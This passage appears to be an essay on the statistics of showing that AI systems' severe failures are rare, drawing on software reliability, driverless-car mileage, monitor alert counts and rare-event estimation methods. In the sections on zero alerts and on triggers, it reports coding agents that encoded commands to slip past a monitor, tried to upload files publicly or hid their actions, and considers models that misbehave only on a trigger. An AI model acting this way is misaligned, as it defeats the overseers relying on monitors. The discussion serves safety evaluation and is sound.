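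A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, operation can build confidence in a fix only if the repaired software runs for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A good record with earlier fixes gives only limited assurance. If n earlier products of the same method all met the target, and the assessor had no prior opinion of the method, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next product still has about an 8% chance of missing the target.

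In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers found the basic message of their earlier paper still valid. They rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into it, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence is practical to collect. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt had moved from test length to whether the program that judges the results can be trusted, which is also the main doubt about a model grader. Safety standards have not resolved the difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

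### What larger fleets changed

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), made the same argument about driverless cars. American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but only 1.09 deaths. To show that they match that death rate, driverless cars would need the 275 million miles without a death mentioned earlier, which would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Driverless cars will sometimes kill people, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars must go to measure their death rate to within 20%. This requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

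A larger fleet would cover the required miles sooner. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, accepts the calculation but points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. During that time, many people would be travelling in cars whose death rate nobody had yet measured.

In late 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, enough to reveal a large difference from human drivers in injuries within a year, but not in deaths. In a year at that pace, human drivers would injure about 80 people, so a fleet that injured 20 would clearly be doing better, provided that the roads were comparable. Human drivers would cause only 1.1 deaths over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 32% chance of a year without any. If the fleet's death rate matched that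 of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 85 years.

That calculation treats every mile as if the same software had driven it. If a version stays in use for ten weeks, it covers 20 million miles, in which human drivers would cause 0.2 deaths on average. To add up the miles of successive versions, the developer has to argue that each new version is no worse than the last, and under the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier, even slight doubt about this greatly increases the number of miles required.

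### Interpreting zero alerts

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitor had raised no alerts of the highest severity in tens of millions of runs by coding agents inside the company. If there were 30 million runs, the rate of such alerts is below 1 in 10 million. The rate of severe failures could be higher, because a run can go badly wrong without setting off an alert. If the monitor's recall is 50%, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 5 million runs, and if its recall is 1%, as high as 1 in 100,000.

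There is little evidence on the monitor's recall. The monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported independently. If there had been 30 such reports, recall would probably be at least 90% for the kinds of problem that employees notice. Employees are least likely to notice a severe failure in which the agent hid its actions. The main monitor was also an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it could share weaknesses with the agents it checked. OpenAI reduced that risk by checking runs with several monitors, including older models.

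Severe failures could also occur in traffic that isn't monitored. OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. For 30 million monitored runs, there would be about 30,000 unmonitored ones. If 1 in 1,000 of those went severely wrong, there would be 30 failures, ten times the upper bound for all the monitored runs if no failures were found and the monitor had perfect recall. A result from OpenAI's own engineers also doesn't bound the rate among its customers.

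A count of zero failures in pre-release tests needs the same treatment. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate" and cite several published examples. In one, a model trained against scheming never misgraded in 2,800 test runs, which is consistent with a misgrading rate as high as 1.1 in 1,000.

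A list of incidents shows that failures happen, but readers can't turn it into a rate without knowing how much the agents were used. OpenAI, for example, has described agents that encoded commands to get them past a monitor, tried to upload files to the public internet and tried to slip instructions to their own users. If such a list doubles from one quarter to the next, agents may be misbehaving more, people may be using them more, the monitor may have improved, or the company may have become more willing to publish.

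### Near misses and milder failures

When severe failures are too rare to count, a developer can count something milder that tends to precede them. The severe rate is then

(rate of the milder event) × (share of milder events that turn severe).

An agent might delete files without permission in 1 session in 100,000, and 1 in 100 of those deletions might destroy data that nobody had backed up. Data loss would then occur in 1 session in 10 million, so the developer needs far fewer sessions to see whether unauthorized deletions have become rarer than to see whether data loss has.

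Near misses help estimate the severe failure rate only if the share of them that are severe is known from another source, such as the record of an earlier version. Suppose the developer reviews 10 million sessions and finds 100 deletions, none of them severe. By the rule of three, the share of deletions that are severe is below 3%, which puts the severe rate below 3 in 10 million sessions. Applying the rule directly to 10 million sessions without a severe failure gives the same limit, without counting the deletions.

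A fix may change the share of near misses that turn severe, so a share measured on an earlier version may no longer be accurate. If retraining stops the agent from deleting temporary files but not databases, deletions could fall by half while the number of wiped databases stays the same, which would double the share that are severe.

Even well-documented ratios depend on what people count. Kalra and Paddock's figures give 174 reported crashes for each death on American roads, or an estimated 350 if unreported crashes are included. A driverless fleet whose sensors record every scrape would therefore seem to have too many crashes per death when compared with the ratio for reported crashes. Its true ratio could also differ, because a car that avoids the mistakes of drunk or tired drivers may make other mistakes at higher speeds.

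The developer could learn more about the share by replaying near misses. Each of the 100 sessions could be replayed 100 times from just before the deletion, in a sealed copy of the environment. If none of the 10,000 replays destroyed unbacked data, the share for those sessions would probably be below 0.03%. That limit would apply only to those 100 starting points. If one deletion in 1,000 begins in circumstances where disaster is likely, a sample of 100 would usually include no such deletion.

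### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues introduced a method to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test set. It uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing the failure.

They measure the probability p for each test prompt and rank the prompts by it. In a sample of 1,000, the highest p is a rough estimate of p for the riskiest prompt in every 1,000. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions −ln p for the riskiest prompt in n shrinks as a power of n. They fit that curve to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to larger n.

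For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 leads to a failure once in 10⁸ answers, and the riskiest in 1,000 once in 10⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will lead to a failure once in about 30,000 answers, and the riskiest in a million once in about 340. A developer could therefore learn from 1,000 harmless answers that failures are likely when the system receives many more prompts.

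Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about 50-fold, so some errors must have been very large.

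The forecast assumes that test prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution and that the ten riskiest test prompts already show the shape of the tail. It can't account for failures that occur only on kinds of requests missing from the test set. With a typical error of this size, the method is better for warning that a failure will probably appear than for deciding whether a fix has halved the failure rate.

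### Estimating rare failures offline

Developers can also make a rare failure common on purpose, count it there, and calculate back to the original rate. Reichherzer and colleagues do this for fixes made by retraining. Retraining changes the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Their method, ALE, reverses the change and exaggerates it:

log p_α = log p_old + α × (log p_old − log p_new) + a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

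The model at α = −1 is the repaired one, and the model at α = 0 is the old one. Higher values push the model further from the repair, and the failure becomes frequent. The researchers choose a suitable α with a scan that needs no labels. They then label a single batch of 1,024 answers at that setting, count the failures, and use the word probabilities of the failed answers to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. Extending a straight line from there to α = −1 gives an estimate of the repaired model's failure rate.

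The main example is Qwen3-8B, an open model retrained to compare passwords without leaking information through timing. At α = 4.5, the insecure version appeared in 124 of the 1,024 answers. The repaired model is 5.5 steps away, so an error of 0.2 in the slope would change the final estimate by a factor of three.

In 41 comparisons with direct counts, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the count, for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000. Counting failures that rare directly can take hundreds of thousands of labelled answers. Two of the four larger misses were in the harder tests, where the model wrote whole functions. One of these two estimates was five times the true rate, and the other was an eighth of it.

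ALE is well suited to checking whether a fix worked, because the same batch covers both the old and new models. It doesn't apply to a fix that only adds a filter. It assumes that the line stays straight between the exaggerated model and the real one, and that the failure lies along the direction in which retraining moved the model. The evidence so far comes from one model and short pieces of code.

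In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and redistribute the sampling effort. The model writes many answers at once, and each gets a weight equal to its share of the total probability. At set points, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the failure. It copies answers in groups with few, drops some in groups with many, and divides each group's weight equally among its remaining answers. For example, if ten answers that seem likely to fail together hold 1% of the weight and the method expands them to 100, each then carries 0.01%. If five of those end in failure, they add 0.05% to the estimated rate. The researchers prove that the estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped.

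A method can be accurate on average but unreliable in a single run. In a test on toxic stories from a very small model, direct sampling of about a million answers gave a rate of 1.24 per 100,000, which corresponds to only 13 toxic stories. With 14,336 answers per run, the best version of the new method averaged 1.29 per 100,000 over 40 runs, but the standard deviation across runs was 2.0 per 100,000, more than the rate itself. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling when it grouped answers by the model's internal activity early on, and less than half as efficient when it used only the toxicity score.

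Its samples are easier to reuse, however. When the researchers widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, which raised the true rate more than sixfold, estimates from the method's better versions still came within about 2% of the new rate. Two competing methods that steer the model towards the failure underestimated it by about 60%. Developers often revise what counts as a failure, so reusable samples could matter more than the modest gain in speed.

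Still rarer events are harder to estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in models with one to four layers. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. A method that recombines the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but it scored worse than the recombination method when they penalised underestimates heavily. For a severe failure, a developer would usually accept overestimates because they lead to unnecessary caution rather than harm.

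ALE and weighted ensemble sampling mostly start from prompts that the researchers chose. To estimate the failure rate on live traffic, the developer has to average the results over live prompts. If only one prompt in a million can trigger a severe failure, a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly miss it, however accurately the method estimates the failure probability for each sampled prompt.

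### Failure types nobody has seen yet

All of these substitutes require the developer to know which failure to look for. After a fix, the most serious remaining risk may be a different kind of failure.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a failure type not seen before. The problem resembles estimating how likely the next animal in a survey is to belong to a new species. Their test bets that this chance is below some value u. Each session multiplies the score by

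1 + λ(u − Z),

where Z is 1 if the session reveals a new type of failure and 0 otherwise. The researchers spread the money over many bet sizes λ and many starting times, so that a burst of new types early on doesn't ruin every bet. The chance they are estimating can only fall, because a type can be new only once. A limit that held yesterday therefore still holds today, and the developer may check after every session and stop when the limit is low enough.

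The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A model grader examined 1,033 suspect sessions and sorted the failures into 538 types, an average of fewer than two sessions per type. The chance that the next session would contain a new type of failure started at about 15%. Showing that it had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average when every label was correct. With a cheap grader and occasional checks, it took 8,943 sessions but only 896 checked labels. The method's upper limit on this chance held throughout 97% of the trials, compared with the guaranteed 95%.

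Showing that the chance of a new type of failure is at most 1 in 10 million, rather than 1 in 10, would take about 30 million sessions in a row without one, even with the best possible bet. That is the same number as for a known failure. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides failures into types. If "deletes something it shouldn't" is a single type, a wiped database does not count as new once the developer has seen a lost spreadsheet row. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how much harm a failure does. They add that no sampling method can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

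### Failures that cluster or wait for a trigger

An average rate can also hide a much higher rate in one context. Suppose a medical assistant fails severely in 1 conversation in 10 million, but every failure occurs when a user asks about one drug combination, which comes up once in 100,000 conversations. The failure rate in those conversations is 1 in 100. It is hard to know which context to check, but a developer that does know needs only about 300 conversations from it without a failure to show that the rate there is below 1%. Showing that the average rate is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million such conversations from general traffic.

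Monitoring can also miss failures because of their timing. Two services could each have 365 severe failures a year, but on the first they occur at random, about once a day, while on the second they all occur on the day a yearly update changes the format of a date. A month of perfect monitoring would find about 30 failures on the first service but would have a 92% chance of finding none on the second.

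The rule of three and the sequential tests described earlier assume that future conversations will resemble the ones already reviewed. This assumption fails if the model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that hasn't occurred yet, such as a certain date or access to a tool that nobody has connected. Even a billion clean conversations without the trigger are no evidence of how the model will behave when it is present. Engineers can search for triggers by changing dates, tools and permissions in tests, but they can't judge from the number of clean conversations whether they have searched enough.

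### When one event is too many

A monitor that relies on observed failures can't raise an alarm until some have happened. If the sequential test described earlier is scaled down to a tolerable rate of 1 in 10 million and a feared rate of 3 in 10 million, each failure triples the score, so the score can't reach the alarm threshold of 20 before the third failure. At the feared rate, the alarm takes 26 million cases on average, by which time about eight severe failures have occurred. That would make the test excellent for monitoring false promises of background work, poor for wiped databases, and useless for an event that kills many people.

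Setting the rollback threshold at one failure doesn't solve the problem, because that failure has already happened by the time the rollback starts. The developer also can't watch for long enough to rule out a first failure. To keep the chance of even one event over the next ten years below 1%, the expected number of events in that time must be below 0.01. Showing this from failure-free operation alone takes 300 times as much use as the system will see in those ten years, or 3,000 years at constant traffic.

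Protection therefore has to come from measures that don't depend on having seen the event, such as withholding a tool, requiring a person's approval before an irreversible step, or not releasing the system. Littlewood and Strigini offer a similar choice in their later article. If nobody can show that a system meets its target, people can decline to use it, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a weaker target. Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting a weaker target as a social and political judgement about acceptable risk, and say engineers shouldn't disguise it by stretching the evidence.

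Defenders of monitoring can reply that it still limits how long a failure lasts and how often it recurs. Suppose a severe failure occurs once a day and the developer shuts off the affected feature as soon as the monitor catches one. On average, there will be 1.25 failures before the shutdown if the monitor's recall is 80%, and about ten even if it is only 10%, plus any that occur while staff respond. Without a monitor, there could be 365 in a year.

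A monitor that acts during a session can sometimes prevent the worst of the first failure too. When the monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model pauses a session, the user can resume it if the alarm was false, so many false alarms are tolerable. If such a monitor wrongly paused 1 session in 10,000 on a service with 10 million sessions a day, 1,000 users a day would have to check what their agent was doing. That could be worthwhile if it stopped one agent halfway through copying a company's files to the internet. Pausing would not help if the harm came from a single command that finished before the monitor had checked it.
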